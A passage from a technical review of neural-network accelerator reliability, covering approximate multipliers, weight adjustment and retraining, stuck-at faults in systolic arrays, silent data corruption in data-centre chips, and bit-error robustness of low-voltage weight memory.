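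The design assumes a chip divided into a few tiles, each with a single type of multiplier. The search decides which type each tile contains and which tile computes each layer, so several layers share a type. Even with 20 multipliers, four tiles and 50 layers, there are more than 10^35 combinations, far too many to test. ALWANN therefore uses a genetic algorithm:

1. Start with 36 candidates, each of which uses one multiplier in every layer.
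2. Measure each candidate's accuracy on 1,000 images and estimate its energy use.
3. Keep the 50 best, giving priority to those that no other candidate beats on both accuracy and energy.
4. Create 50 new candidates by mixing the settings of two existing ones, and sometimes change one setting at random.
5. Return to step 2, for 30 rounds in all.

With exact 8-bit multipliers, ResNet-50 classified 89.15% of the images correctly. One of the designs that the search found used 70.02% of the multiplication energy and reached 88.58%, a loss of 0.57 percentage points. A milder design used 83.29% of the energy and reached 89.30%, though its gain of 15 images in 10,000 over the exact network may well be due to chance.

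Larger energy savings reduced accuracy further. At 57.74% of the energy, accuracy fell to 85.00%. An exact ResNet-14 reaches 85.55% and needs about half as much energy for its multiplications, so it is the better choice where 85% accuracy is acceptable.

### Adjusting the weights

ALWANN also changes the stored weights. Some weights produce larger errors than others on a given multiplier, and a neighbouring value may give a better product. For each weight *w*, the program picks the replacement *w′* that minimizes the total error over all inputs *a*:

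*w′* = the value that minimizes Σₐ |*M*(*a*, *w′*) − *aw*|.

Suppose a toy multiplier has *M*(*a*, 2) = *a* and *M*(*a*, 3) = 2*a*. A weight of 2 should give 2*a*, but if it is stored as 2, the multiplier returns only *a*, and the errors over the inputs 0 to 3 add up to 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. The program stores the weight as 3 instead, because the multiplier then returns exactly 2*a* and the total error is zero.

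For one real multiplier, 7C1, the adjustment changed 39 of the 256 possible weight values by one and reduced the mean error distance from 87.3 to 69.7. Mrazek and colleagues then compared 510 approximate versions of ResNet-8 with and without it. The adjustment raised accuracy in 370 of them, by 8.2 points on average, and lowered it in the others by an average of 1.4 points. It can lower accuracy because it minimizes the error of single products without accounting for the bias of the whole sum, and treats all inputs as equally common regardless of which ones the network produces.

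Whether the adjusted network still counts as untouched depends on what the test is for. It is still frozen in the sense that it has had no further training. The adjustment uses only a table of the multiplier's errors, without pictures or labels, and takes about a tenth of a second. But it changes the weights, and the new ones would probably do worse on a chip with exact multipliers. The 88.58% accuracy reflects both the network and the adjustment, so it does not measure how well the original weights tolerate the multipliers.

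The search also needs labelled images to compare its candidates, so an engineer with a proprietary network and no images could adjust the weights but not run the search. In effect, the search fits the hardware to the network, whereas retraining would do the reverse.

### How much of the saving is real

The 30% saving applies only to multiplications in the convolutional layers, not to additions, control logic or memory. Armeniakos and colleagues report that main memory takes between 30% and 80% of the energy in such systems. Even if multiplication used all the remaining energy, a 30% cut would save only 6% to 21% of the total.

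The accuracy figure also has a weakness, because the 1,000 images that guided the search were among the 10,000 on which Mrazek and colleagues reported the final accuracy. With some 1,500 candidates, the search will favour a few that happen to suit those 1,000 images. If that luck added 2 points to the winner's accuracy on them, it would add 0.2 points on the full set, and the true loss would be nearer 0.8 points than 0.6. The effect is too small to overturn the result, but using separate images for the search would have avoided it.

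It is less clear that the search itself helped much. In the table above, NGR in every layer of ResNet-50 uses 70.6% of the power and loses 0.96 points. PKY uses 65.0% and loses 1.14 points, with no search or weight adjustment. ALWANN's design uses 69.12% of the energy and loses 1.05 points. The comparison is rough because the exact networks in the two studies differ slightly and PKY may not have been among the original 36 multipliers. Still, choosing a good multiplier seems to matter more here than assigning different ones to different layers.

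Spantidi, Zervakis and colleagues (2021), in *Positive/Negative Approximate Multipliers for DNN Accelerators*, tested ALWANN's method on seven networks and four datasets, but allowed only one type of multiplier per network. With accuracy losses limited to 1 point, the energy saving averaged only 4.27%, and 3.77% on CIFAR-10. The restriction probably explains just part of the gap, since NGR alone saved 29% in ResNet-50. Spantidi and colleagues also counted the energy of the whole MAC unit, including its adder, and some of their networks, such as MobileNetV2, are compact and have less redundancy to absorb errors.

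Their own multiplier can switch between exact operation, rounding its input down and rounding it up. Within each filter, they round down for half of the weights that share a value and round up for the other half, so that the errors cancel on average. Removing the bias this way saved 18.33% within the same accuracy limits, about four times as much as a well-chosen fixed multiplier, still without retraining.

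### Simulation by lookup table

These groups all measured accuracy in simulation rather than building a chip. An approximate multiplier always gives the same product for the same inputs, so a table with 65,536 entries describes an 8-bit one completely, as long as the circuit works as designed. The simulator looks up every product in the table and otherwise runs the network as usual. This simulation is exact but slow. ALWANN's ran at about a tenth of the speed of ordinary multiplication on the same processor, and the search and final tests for ResNet-50 took 7.5 days. TFApprox, a later tool, moves the lookups to a graphics processor, which can run thousands of them at once.

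In the library study, Mrazek and colleagues used TFApprox to find out which layers of ResNet-8 tolerate approximation. They ranked the multipliers by power and each of five error measures, picked ten from each ranking, and had 35 after removing duplicates. They then replaced the exact multipliers in one layer at a time, for a total of 7 × 35 = 245 experiments.

A layer in the network's last stage offered the best trade-off, partly because it performs 28.2% of all the multiplications. Halving the energy per multiplication there saves 14.1% of the total multiplication energy. The first layer performs only 2.09% of the multiplications, so the same change saves about 1%, however well the layer tolerates errors. Testing one layer at a time doesn't show how errors from several layers combine, so ALWANN evaluates complete assignments of multipliers to layers.

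In the table above, PKY lowers accuracy by 13.9 points on ResNet-8 but only 1.1 on ResNet-50, which contradicts researchers' common claim that deeper networks are more sensitive to approximation. Task difficulty may matter more than depth. When Zervakis and colleagues removed five columns from the multipliers, the same six designs lost an average of 2.93 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.22 on CIFAR-100.

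### Retraining for a particular multiplier

The estimate of 89 days for retraining a 50-layer network dates from 2019. Meng and colleagues retrained ResNet-18 for a 7-bit approximate multiplier in one to two and a half hours on one graphics card. The networks and procedures differ, but time is no longer much of an obstacle for anyone who has the training images.

Retraining runs the network forwards with lookup tables and then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the result. The second step needs the multiplier's gradient, the rate at which the product changes with one of its inputs. For an exact multiplier and a weight of 10, the product rises by 10 whenever the input rises by 1. With an approximate multiplier, the product rises in steps because the multiplier often ignores the lowest bits. Its true gradient is zero on each step and very large at the edges, which is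 useless for training, so most programs use the exact multiplier's gradient.

Meng and colleagues use gradients that follow the approximate circuit more closely. One method averages neighbouring products to smooth out the steps, then measures the slope. The other uses a single average slope for each weight. For a weight of 10 on one of their multipliers, that slope is 9.07.

The tests covered 14 multipliers in VGG19 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Before retraining, the average accuracy was 25.94%, but results varied widely. In ResNet-18, three of the multipliers left the accuracy above 86%, and the other eleven reduced it to below 28%, in most cases close to the 10% expected from guessing. Retraining with the exact multiplier's gradient raised the overall average to 84.52%, and retraining with the new gradients raised it to about 88.3%, compared with 92% to 94% for exact multipliers.

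Retraining makes it possible to use multipliers that need much less power. With a multiplier that uses 28% of the exact multiplier's power, ResNet-18's accuracy was 27.47% before retraining and 93.03% after, 0.7 points below the exact version. ALWANN saved 30% of the multiplication energy with a similar loss of accuracy, whereas this multiplier saves 72%.

The gain on ImageNet is just as large. With a 4-bit multiplier that drops two columns, ResNet-50 went from 0.10% accuracy, the level expected from guessing among 1,000 classes, to 74.38%. Some of the initial loss may come from the 4-bit format rather than the multiplier. Using the exact multiplier's gradient gave 74.03%, so the choice of gradient hardly mattered in this case.

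Meng and colleagues report a much larger advantage for four vision transformers, an average of 75.47% against 51.79% for an existing retraining program. The gap probably comes partly from other differences between the two programs, not only from their gradients. One of the multipliers is so close to exact that both methods should use nearly the same gradient, but the gap with that multiplier is still between 4.5 and 17.4 points.

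### Multipliers on a programmable chip

*FAME* (Saha, Amirafshar and colleagues, 2026) avoids lookup tables by building the multipliers on an FPGA. It tests 27 multipliers with ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 on ImageNet. ResNet-18 took 130 milliseconds per image, the same as with exact multipliers, so the 50,000 test images take about 1.8 hours. Generating each new circuit takes another 25 minutes.

FAME's advertised speed-up of up to 3.47 times is relative to a lookup-table simulator on an old desktop processor. A simulator on a small graphics processor took 89 milliseconds, which was faster than FAME, but it used more energy per picture. FAME runs some layers, including the first and last, on an ordinary processor with exact arithmetic, so the tests do not show how approximate products would affect those layers. In MobileNetV2, they make up 53% of the layers but only about a tenth of the computation.

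An approximate multiplier may be exact for certain weights, whatever the input, and the group's retraining method uses this. One of their multipliers is exact for 80 of the 256 possible weight values. They retrain the network with ordinary arithmetic but allow only those values, plus 127, which the number format requires. Before the network runs on the chip, they round every 127 to the nearest exact value, 120. The network then makes no multiplication errors in these layers, even though the multiplier's error probability over all inputs has not changed.

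Training for the approximate multiplier reduced the accuracy loss from 17.1 to 0.6 points on ResNet-18 and from 4.2 to 2.3 points on MobileNetV2. Saha and colleagues had already retrained the ResNet-18 network that lost 17.1 points for exact 8-bit weights, so its improvement shows the benefit of training for this multiplier in particular.

The method works less well for cruder multipliers, which are exact for fewer weights. With only 16 exact values, ResNet-18 still reached about 65.9% accuracy, down from 69.76% for the original network, but MobileNetV2 fell from 72.15% to 23.77%. The multiplier makes no errors on the allowed weights, and most of the loss comes from restricting and rounding the weights. Converting the activations to 8 bits lowers accuracy by one to two points on average.

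## Permanent faults in a grid of multipliers

A multiplier with a wire stuck at 0 or 1 repeats its errors, as an approximate multiplier does, but its errors are unintended and can be far larger. Accelerators send many different weights through each multiplier, so one faulty multiplier can disturb every layer of a network.

### How a systolic array multiplies

Many accelerators arrange their MAC units in a systolic array, the kind of grid that ENFOR-SA simulates. The first version of Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) has a 256-by-256 array, or 65,536 units. *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2018) describes how such a grid computes a fully connected layer.

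1. The chip loads one weight into each unit, where it stays while the inputs pass through.
2. The inputs enter from the left, one per row, and move one unit to the right in each clock cycle. Each row starts one cycle after the row above.
3. Each unit multiplies its weight by the passing input, adds the product to the sum arriving from the unit above, and passes the new sum down.
4. The finished sum leaves at the bottom of the column, so each column computes one neuron.

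In a column of two units with weights 2 and 3 and inputs 4 and 5, the upper unit computes 2 × 4 = 8 and passes it down, and the lower unit adds 3 × 5 = 15 to get 23. A full grid needs only 2 × 256 + 1,000 = 1,512 cycles to process 1,000 sets of inputs, because all the units work at the same time and the chip reads each weight from memory once.

Most layers are larger than the grid, so the chip divides their weights into blocks of 256 by 256 and processes the blocks one after another. A layer with 2,000 inputs and 2,000 neurons needs 8 × 8 = 64 blocks, some of them only partly full. Each unit uses the weight at its position in every block, so it uses between 49 and 64 of the layer's weights every time the network processes an input.

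### Four faulty units out of 65,536

Suppose the bit worth 64 is stuck at 1 in the sum that the upper unit passes down. The 8 becomes 72, and the column outputs 87 instead of 23. The stuck bit also adds 64 to every later sum in which it should be 0.

In the large layer, each neuron has 2,000 inputs, so its sum takes eight passes through the column, and every pass goes through the faulty unit. The column also computes seven or eight neurons. One stuck unit can therefore disturb up to eight neurons, each up to eight times, before the next layer uses the same grid.

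Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of permanent faults using a model of the grid that describes every logic gate. They set randomly chosen internal wires permanently to 0 or 1 and ran trained networks on the damaged grid. One network, with three hidden layers of 2,000 neurons each, classified speech sounds from the TIMIT recordings into 183 classes. Four faulty units reduced its accuracy from 74.13% to 39.69%.

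Those four units make up 0.006% of the grid and hold about the same share of the network's 12 million weights. But if they lie in different columns, they can disturb up to 32 neurons (1.6%) in each hidden layer. The errors were also large, because the stuck wires often affected the high bits of a unit's output. Zhang and colleagues found that the network's final scores were much larger on the faulty grid than on a working one.

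The last layer is probably the most vulnerable. Each of its 183 classes has its own column, and a fault that makes one column's sum very large can make the classifier choose that class whatever the speaker said. If four units at random positions are faulty, the chance that at least one is in these columns is about 99%, although some faults will be too small to have this effect.

### Bypassing a faulty unit

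Each weight always goes to the same unit, so an engineer who knows which unit is broken also knows which weights it affects. Zhang and colleagues add a bypass to every unit that can send the sum from above straight to the unit below, which makes the grid about 9% larger. Bypassing a unit has the same effect as setting all its weights to zero. They call the method fault-aware pruning because removing weights from a network is usually called pruning.

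In the two-unit column, bypassing the upper unit gives 15 instead of 23, an error of 8, compared with 64 when the faulty unit stays in use. The difference can be much greater in a full column. With signed 8-bit numbers, a product is never larger than 16,384, but a sum of 256 products can reach about 4 million and needs a bit worth about 2 million. If this bit sticks, the error can be 128 times the largest possible product. Bypassing the unit removes one product, which is usually small because most weights and activations are close to zero.

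Loading a zero weight into the faulty unit is not enough, because the sum from above would still pass through the broken adder, where the stuck bit could corrupt it.

A chip could also stop using every column that contains a faulty unit. The network would then give exactly the right results, but more slowly. This seems a good solution for four faulty units, since the chip loses at most four of its 256 columns. It fails when faults are common, because if one unit in 256 is faulty and the faults are spread at random, about 63% of the columns contain at least one.

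With bypassing alone, the speech network and a small network for handwritten digits lost almost no accuracy when 25% of the units were faulty, but both lost accuracy at 50%. AlexNet, which Zhang and colleagues tested on photographs, declined markedly at lower fault rates. They attribute this to how the grid handles convolutional layers, where a single unit holds all the weights that connect one input channel to one filter. In AlexNet's first layer, the input channels are the three colours, and each filter has 363 weights. One faulty unit removes 121 of them. If half the units are faulty, about one filter in eight loses all three colours and detects nothing.

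### Retraining around the faults

Zhang and colleagues then retrained the networks with the missing weights held at zero, so that the remaining weights could compensate. With half the units faulty, the speech network came within 0.1 points of its original accuracy, and AlexNet within 8 points. Retraining AlexNet for 25 passes through the training images took up to an hour. With 25% of the units faulty, five passes worked nearly as well as 25 and took 12 minutes.

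The hour of retraining produces a network for only one chip, because every chip has its own pattern of faults. Hanif and Shafique (2023), in *eFAT*, timed a single round of retraining on one graphics card. It took 13.9 seconds for VGG11 on CIFAR-10 and about 150 minutes for VGG16 on ImageNet. At those speeds, one round for each of 1,000 faulty chips would take about four hours for VGG11 and 104 days for VGG16.

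Hanif and Shafique reduce the total retraining by retraining the network for each chip only as much as that chip's fault rate requires, which may be not at all if the chip is lightly damaged. They also retrain one network for several chips at once, treating a unit as faulty if it is faulty on any of them. If two chips each have 5% of their units faulty, in unrelated places, 9.75% of units are treated as faulty. The retraining needed rises faster than the fault rate, so sharing a network is worthwhile mainly when the chips have many faults in the same places.

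Other methods avoid retraining by changing where the weights go. Hanif and Shafique describe an earlier one that assigns the least important weights to the bypassed units. *Decomposable Architecture and Fault Mitigation Methodology for Deep Learning Accelerators* (2023) rearranges the data and corrects the numbers using their signs. With this method, ResNet-18 lost less than 0.5% accuracy on ImageNet when 0.1% of the MAC units were faulty. In a 256 by 256 grid, that rate would mean about 65 faulty units, compared with the four that ruined the speech network.

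An engineer must locate a faulty unit before bypassing it. Zhang and colleagues assume that factory tests do this, but a fault that appears later needs another test. *FLARE* (2026) locates the faulty unit in one step, using the results from specially constructed inputs. In tests with 16-bit integers and weights from a small language model, the method almost never failed on grids of up to 256 by 256.

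### Faults in approximate multipliers

A chip may have both approximate and faulty multipliers. Siddique, Basu and Hoque (2021), in *Exploring Fault-Energy Trade-offs in Approximate DNN Hardware Accelerators*, tested this combination with multipliers from the EvoApprox library. They trained fully connected networks with exact arithmetic, converted them to 8 bits, and replaced the multipliers without retraining. They then made one bit of the multiplier's output stick at 0 or 1 in one layer at a time.

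If the approximation and the fault acted independently, their accuracy losses would simply add up. Any difference from that sum is the interaction:

interaction = loss from both − loss from approximation alone − loss from the fault alone.

The table applies this to the group's results for handwritten digits, using a network with tanh activation. The stuck bit is in the first layer and always reads 0. Losses are in percentage points relative to the network's accuracy without approximation or faults, which is 94.81%.

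| Multiplier and stuck bit | Approximation alone | Fault alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KX2, tenth bit | 0.28 | 8.27 | 9.12 | 0.57 |
| KTY, seventh bit | 26.62 | 0.62 | 34.49 | 7.25 |
| KTY, tenth bit | 26.62 | 8.27 | 78.51 | 43.62 |

With KTY, the tenth-bit fault lowers the network's accuracy from 68.19% to 16.3%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. Most of the total loss comes from the combination of the fault and KTY's inexact products, not from either alone. With KX2, whose products are much more accurate, the total loss is very nearly the sum of the two separate losses.

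One likely reason is that approximation reduces the network's margin for error. When KTY narrows the correct digit's lead over the runner-up, a smaller disturbance is enough to reverse their order. A bit stuck at 0 also affects different products, because it does harm only where the product should have a 1, and an approximate multiplier produces 1s in different places from an exact one.

The severe interaction occurred in a network too inaccurate for practical use. KTY alone makes it misread nearly a third of the digits, whereas the search in ALWANN accepted accuracy losses of around half a point. The networks are also small, with about 334,000 weights in the one for digits, and both datasets are easy, since Fashion-MNIST, the other one, contains only small grey pictures of clothes. In *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) warn against generalizing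 from one network to another and note that even updating the weights could change the result.

### The baseline behind 66% and 9%

Siddique and colleagues state in their summary that an approximate network can lose 66% accuracy from a permanent fault, but an exact one only 9%. The figures come from a Fashion-MNIST network with a fault in the last layer, and the approximate version uses KTY multipliers. Both losses are relative to the fault-free exact network, so only the 66-point loss includes the accuracy that the KTY multipliers lose without any fault.

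Isolating the fault's effect would require comparing the faulty approximate network with the same network before the fault. If KTY alone caused the same loss here as on the digits, about 27 points, the fault would account for 39 of the 66 points. That would be about four times the 9-point loss, instead of about seven times.

The choice of baseline can matter even more. With a fault in its last layer, the digit network using another multiplier, L1G, lost about 30 points relative to the exact network but only about 3 relative to the fault-free L1G network, so nearly all of the 30-point loss came from the approximation. *EPSILON* (Khalil and Hoque, 2025) repeats the comparison of 66% with 9% without giving its baseline, to argue that approximate accelerators need special protection.

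Some of the original losses are hard to interpret. Siddique and colleagues report losses of about 98% to 100% for faults in the highest bits. These cannot be percentage points, since the digit network starts at 94.81% accuracy, and a network that gave the same answer every time would still get about 10% right.

*Exposing Reliability Degradation and Mitigation in Approximate DNNs under Permanent Faults* (Siddique and Hoque, 2023) followed up with larger networks and found mixed results. The study made the top product bit stick in 8% of the grid's units. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 82% to 69% with exact multipliers and from 63% to 25% with approximate ones, an interaction of 25 points. For the digit network, it fell from 96% to 52% with exact multipliers and from 90% to 52% with approximate ones. The exact network lost more accuracy in this case, so the interaction is −6 points.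 The digit figures may contain a mistake, because the paper elsewhere reports 76% accuracy for the exact network with twice as many faulty units.

Approximation can make a network more resilient to faults. In *Reliable and Efficient hardware for Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks*, Pappalardo, Piri and colleagues (2024) ran LeNet-5, a small convolutional network for digits, on a simulated grid of 28 by 28 units and held single bits at 0 or 1 in the weights entering the units. They call a fault critical if it changes the predicted class or lowers the confidence by more than 5%.

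| Multiplier | Fault-free accuracy | Critical faults |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, 16-bit | 99.07% | 23.24% |
| Exact, 8-bit | 99.05% | 12.34% |
| 34P | 98.24% | 2.83% |
| 2QH | 99.1% | 16.23% |
| 2R5 | 99.06% | 17.34% |
| 2TE | 9.8% | 68.76% |

With 34P, the product does not depend on the three lowest bits of the weight, so an error in those bits has no effect. Pappalardo and colleagues report an eightfold reduction in critical faults relative to the 16-bit grid, but the reduction is about fourfold relative to the exact 8-bit grid, which uses the same number format as the approximate ones. 2QH and 2R5 leave the fault-free accuracy intact but increase the share of critical faults, so choosing a multiplier by accuracy alone is risky.

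### Defective chips in data centres

The experiments with 25% or 50% faulty units model a chip with far more defects than chips in service have. Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues (2025) note in *Veritas* that Google, Alibaba and Meta have all found silent corruption in about one in 1,000 of their CPUs. The group's own fleet tests assume a single defect per chip.

Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, give more detail from Google's data centres. They estimate that about 5,000 chips per million pass the factory tests with a manufacturing defect that shows up later, against an industry target of 100 to 500. About 1,000 per million cause silent data corruption, with rates ranging from 318 to 1,857 across eleven computing platforms. These are lower limits, because a chip counts only if a test has exposed its defect,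 and some platforms have had less time in service or weaker tests.

A defective chip in service also fails far less often than a simulated grid with a stuck unit. Mitra and colleagues inserted checks into thousands of training jobs on machine-learning accelerators already known to be defective. The median rate was 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 1,100 hours. For defective CPUs, the median was about one every 1,200 hours. A wrong output may appear only at a certain voltage or temperature, or after a certain sequence of operations. Chatzopoulos and colleagues therefore treat stuck-at faults as an upper limit on the damage from real defects.

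At the median rate, an accelerator that classified 1,000 pictures a second would make one error in about four billion pictures. No measurement of average accuracy would detect errors this rare. The four-unit experiment on the speech network instead concerns a chip with an obvious defect that someone wants to use anyway. Factory tests would find the defect at once, and bypassing it could keep the chip from being scrapped.

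Rare errors also make the faulty part hard to find. On one widely used server platform, tests before deployment found only 12% of the defective machines. Google sent some of the more interesting chips back to their manufacturers, who could not reproduce the fault in 36% of cases. Operators cannot bypass a faulty part without knowing where it is, so they usually replace the whole chip.

### Why CPU figures do not carry over

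Mitra and colleagues find that defects are a problem for every type of computing chip, so a defect rate of one in 1,000 is a reasonable first guess for accelerators, though rates vary sixfold between platforms. The effects of a defect are harder to generalize from one type of chip to another.

Chatzopoulos and colleagues placed stuck-at faults in the arithmetic circuits of five simulated CPU designs. Faults in the integer adders caused the fewest silent corruptions, because programs also use these adders to calculate memory addresses, and a wrong address usually causes a crash. Vector units perform the same operation on several numbers at once, and their results are almost always data. Faults in these units caused silent corruption at rates several orders of magnitude higher. The MAC units of a systolic array also handle only data, so a defect there should seldom stop the program. The study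 gives only relative rates, partly because the true share of defective chips is confidential, so its results can't be used to calculate a failure rate for an accelerator.

In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) injected stuck-at faults into a gate-level model of a data-centre GPU, reduced to two of its processor blocks, and ran 63 small test programs. They observed about 25,000 silent corruptions, nearly as many as the roughly 28,000 crashes, hangs and detected errors combined. In Meta's CPU fleet, by comparison, crashes are at least two to three times as common as silent corruption.

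In Tung and colleagues' simulations of permanent defects, when a fault changed some of a number's bits and left a valid number, it changed only one bit in fewer than 40% of cases. In Alibaba's reports on its CPUs, the share of single-bit changes was 72% to 98%. Part of the gap may be because Alibaba observed real defects rather than simulating them.

Faults in the GPU's control circuits often corrupted between 20% and 75% of a processor block's output. Zhang and colleagues had left control circuits out of their experiment because they take up little of the TPU's area. The GPU results suggest that a circuit's area is a poor predictor of the harm a fault in it can do, although a GPU's control circuits do more work than those of a simple grid.

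About half of the wrong values in the GPU simulation were zeros, which neural networks tolerate well. But the test programs began with their output memory full of zeros, so a result that the chip never wrote also counted as a zero. In a running classifier, the same memory might contain numbers from an earlier layer, so fewer of the wrong values might be zeros. Only 1.01% of the wrong values were infinity or NaN, so a check for them would miss nearly all of the errors.

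According to Ruospo and colleagues, developing a fault model that is both accurate and easy to use is an open problem. Tung and colleagues propose to build one from their measurements. A software tool would first choose which part of the chip is faulty, then draw the type of error, the number of changed bits and their spacing in memory from the patterns recorded for that part.

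## Bit errors in stored weights, random and chosen

Engineers sometimes run a chip's memory at a low voltage to save energy, even though some memory cells then return the wrong bit. The energy needed to read or write a bit grows with the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage by 10% saves 19% of that energy. This saving matters because moving data takes a large part of an accelerator's energy.

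Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021), in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, studied how many bit errors a classifier can tolerate in its weights. They used measurements from 32 memory arrays on a 14-nanometre chip. No cell failed down to a certain voltage. Below it, the bit error rate (the probability that the chip reads a stored bit wrongly) rose exponentially as the voltage fell. Small manufacturing differences give each cell its own lowest working voltage, so the weakest cells fail first and many more fail as the voltage drops further.

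At the voltage where 1% of the bits are wrong, a memory access takes about 30% less energy than at the lowest error-free voltage. The error rates are measurements, but the energy figures come from a circuit simulation and cover only the memory, not the arithmetic.

### A model of random errors

In the group's error model, every bit of every weight has the same probability *p* of flipping. Each bit on a simulated chip is assigned a random number between 0 and 1, and it flips if that number is no larger than *p*. A bit with the number 0.004 is therefore wrong at *p* = 0.5% and at *p* = 1%, but correct at *p* = 0.1%. This imitates real memory, in which cells that fail at one voltage also fail at lower ones. The errors stay in the same places while the voltage is constant, so they resemble permanent faults more than errors caused by particle strikes.

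Most of the tests used SimpleNet, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 5.5 million weights. At 8 bits per weight, the weights take up 44 million bits. With an error rate of 1%, about 440,000 of those bits flip and 7.7% of the weights are corrupted, which is far more damage than in tests that flip one bit per run.

Common error-correcting codes can repair one wrong bit in a 64-bit word, which holds eight of these weights. The probability that a word contains two or more errors is

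1 − (1−*p*)^64 − 64*p*(1−*p*)^63,

which is 13.5% at *p* = 1%. SimpleNet fills about 687,000 words, so some 92,000 of them would have more errors than the code can repair. At *p* = 0.01%, only about 14 would. Error correction therefore works well while errors are rare and fails at the voltages that save the most energy.

### Robust test error

For each error rate, Stutz and colleagues simulated 50 chips, ran the network on 9,000 test images with each chip's errors, and averaged the share of wrong answers. They call this average the robust test error. Subtracting the fault-free test error from it gives the average accuracy drop. They tested all networks on the same 50 chips, so chance differences in the errors cannot explain why one network did better than another.

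With a well-chosen number format and no other preparation, SimpleNet had a test error of 4.32% without faults and a robust test error of 32.05% at *p* = 1%. A repeat with a million simulated chips instead of 50 gave 31.97%, so 50 are enough to estimate the average. The standard deviation between chips was about 6 percentage points, so if the results follow a normal curve, one chip in six would have an error above 38%.

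### Equal accuracy, unequal robustness

Number formats that work equally well without faults can perform very differently once bits flip. The table shows SimpleNet's test error with five ways of converting weights to 8-bit integers. Random guessing among the ten classes would give 90% error.

| Conversion to 8 bits | No faults | *p* = 0.05% | *p* = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scale for the whole network | 4.63% | 86.01% | 90.71% |
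| One scale per layer | 4.36% | 5.51% | 24.76% |
| Separate minimum and maximum per layer, signed integers | 4.36% | 6.47% | 40.78% |
| The same, with unsigned integers | 4.42% | 6.97% | 17.00% |
| The same, with rounding | 4.32% | 5.10% | 11.28% |

The scale determines how much a flip changes a weight. If the largest weight is *q*, each integer step is *q*/127, and flipping the top bit moves the weight by 128 steps, or about *q*. Suppose the largest weight in the network is 1, but one layer has no weight above 0.1. With a single scale for the whole network, a flip can change a weight in that layer by about 1, ten times the layer's largest weight. With a separate scale for the layer, the change is at most about 0.1.

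The differences further down the table are harder to explain. Stutz and colleagues attribute the poor result for signed integers to the sign bit, which no longer matches the sign of the weight when the range is asymmetric around zero. This explanation seems incomplete, because flipping the top bit moves a weight by 128 steps in both formats.

The first four methods drop the fraction when they convert a weight to an integer, and the last one rounds to the nearest integer. Some of the benefit of rounding may have little to do with bit errors. With unsigned integers and no rounding, flipping 0.01% of the bits raised the test error by 2.2 points, but flipping five times as many added only another 0.4 points. A 4-bit network without rounding had an error of about 90% at every rate from 0.01% to 1.5%. Because these losses hardly depend on the number of flips, they probably come from the conversion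 itself.

### Preparing a network for bit errors

The group then changed the training in two ways. The simpler change, weight clipping, resets any weight that exceeds a set limit, such as 0.1, to that limit.

Multiplying a clipped network's weights back up to their usual range hardly changed its robust test error at *p* = 1%, from 8.93% to 9.20%, so clipping does not help merely by making the weights smaller. The proposed explanation is that training rewards high confidence, which requires large differences between the class scores. A network with small weights can produce these differences only by combining many weights, so each weight matters less.

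They tested this explanation by training networks to aim for 90% confidence instead of 100%. With a weight limit of 0.15, the robust test error at *p* = 1% rose from 13.08% to 29.40%, as the explanation predicts. With a limit of 0.05, it rose only from 7.18% to 7.30%, so training for high confidence is probably not the whole explanation.

The second change is training on random bit errors. In every round, the program measures the network's mistakes once with intact weights and once with randomly flipped bits, then adjusts the weights using both results. The flips start only after the network has learned the basics, because flipping bits earlier can prevent it from learning. The method roughly tripled the training time, but the finished network runs as fast as before.

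| 8-bit SimpleNet | No faults | *p* = 0.5% | *p* = 1% | *p* = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best number format only | 4.32% | 11.28% | 32.05% | 68.65% |
| With weight clipping, adjusted to each layer | 4.96% | 6.21% | 7.04% | 8.14% |
| With clipping and bit error training | 4.62% | 5.62% | 6.36% | 7.02% |

Clipping provides most of the gain. At *p* = 1%, it lowers the robust test error by 25 points, and training on bit errors lowers it by another 0.7 points.

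The group concludes that an 8-bit network can save about 20% of the energy while losing less than 0.8 points of accuracy, and a 4-bit network about 30% while losing less than 2 points. An earlier version of the work, *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2020), used the same weight limit in every layer and reported corresponding losses of up to 1 point for 8 bits and 2.5 points for 4 bits.

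These savings assume that only the weights are in low-voltage memory. The same memory usually also holds the input images and the activations, where bit errors do more harm. With the best number format but no special training, a bit error rate of 0.5% raised the test error to 23.7% when it affected the images and to 47.1% when it affected the activations. Training against bit errors in all three places helped, but in one version it raised the fault-free test error to 9.16%.

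Tolerance to bit errors also depends on the task. On handwritten digits, specially trained networks tolerated error rates of up to 20%. On TinyImageNet, a harder collection of photographs, a network in an ordinary 8-bit format lost more than 7 percentage points of accuracy when only 0.001% of its bits flipped.

### What a trained network can still gain

Clipping and bit error training both affect how a network learns its weights, so a frozen network can use neither, but an engineer can still choose its number format. Stutz and colleagues trained some networks without quantization and quantized them afterwards. At *p* = 1%, the robust test error was 51.83% with an ordinary 8-bit format and 30.58% with the best one. At *p* = 0.1%, the best format gave 5.54%, not far above the 4.98% of a network trained with clipping and bit errors. Choosing a good format can therefore give a frozen network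 much of the benefit of those training methods when errors are rare, but not when they are common.

Networks with batch normalization normally rescale their activations using averages stored during training, which no longer match the activations when many weights are wrong. Recalculating the averages from the current batch of images reduced the robust test error from 52.52% to 9.63% at *p* = 0.5%, without changing any weights, but made no improvement at *p* = 0.1%. The method requires the network to process several images together, which may be impractical for a camera that must classify each image immediately.

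For frozen networks, the assumption that errors fall evenly on all bits can be badly wrong. The group measured where errors occurred in three memory chips and applied those patterns to their networks. On the first chip, at a bit error rate of 0.86%, the network with the best format but no special training had a test error of 23.57%, about what the random model predicts. On the second chip, at a bit error rate of about 1%, its test error was 74%, while the random model predicts 32%. On the third, at roughly 0.5%, its test error was 80%, while the random model predicts 11%.

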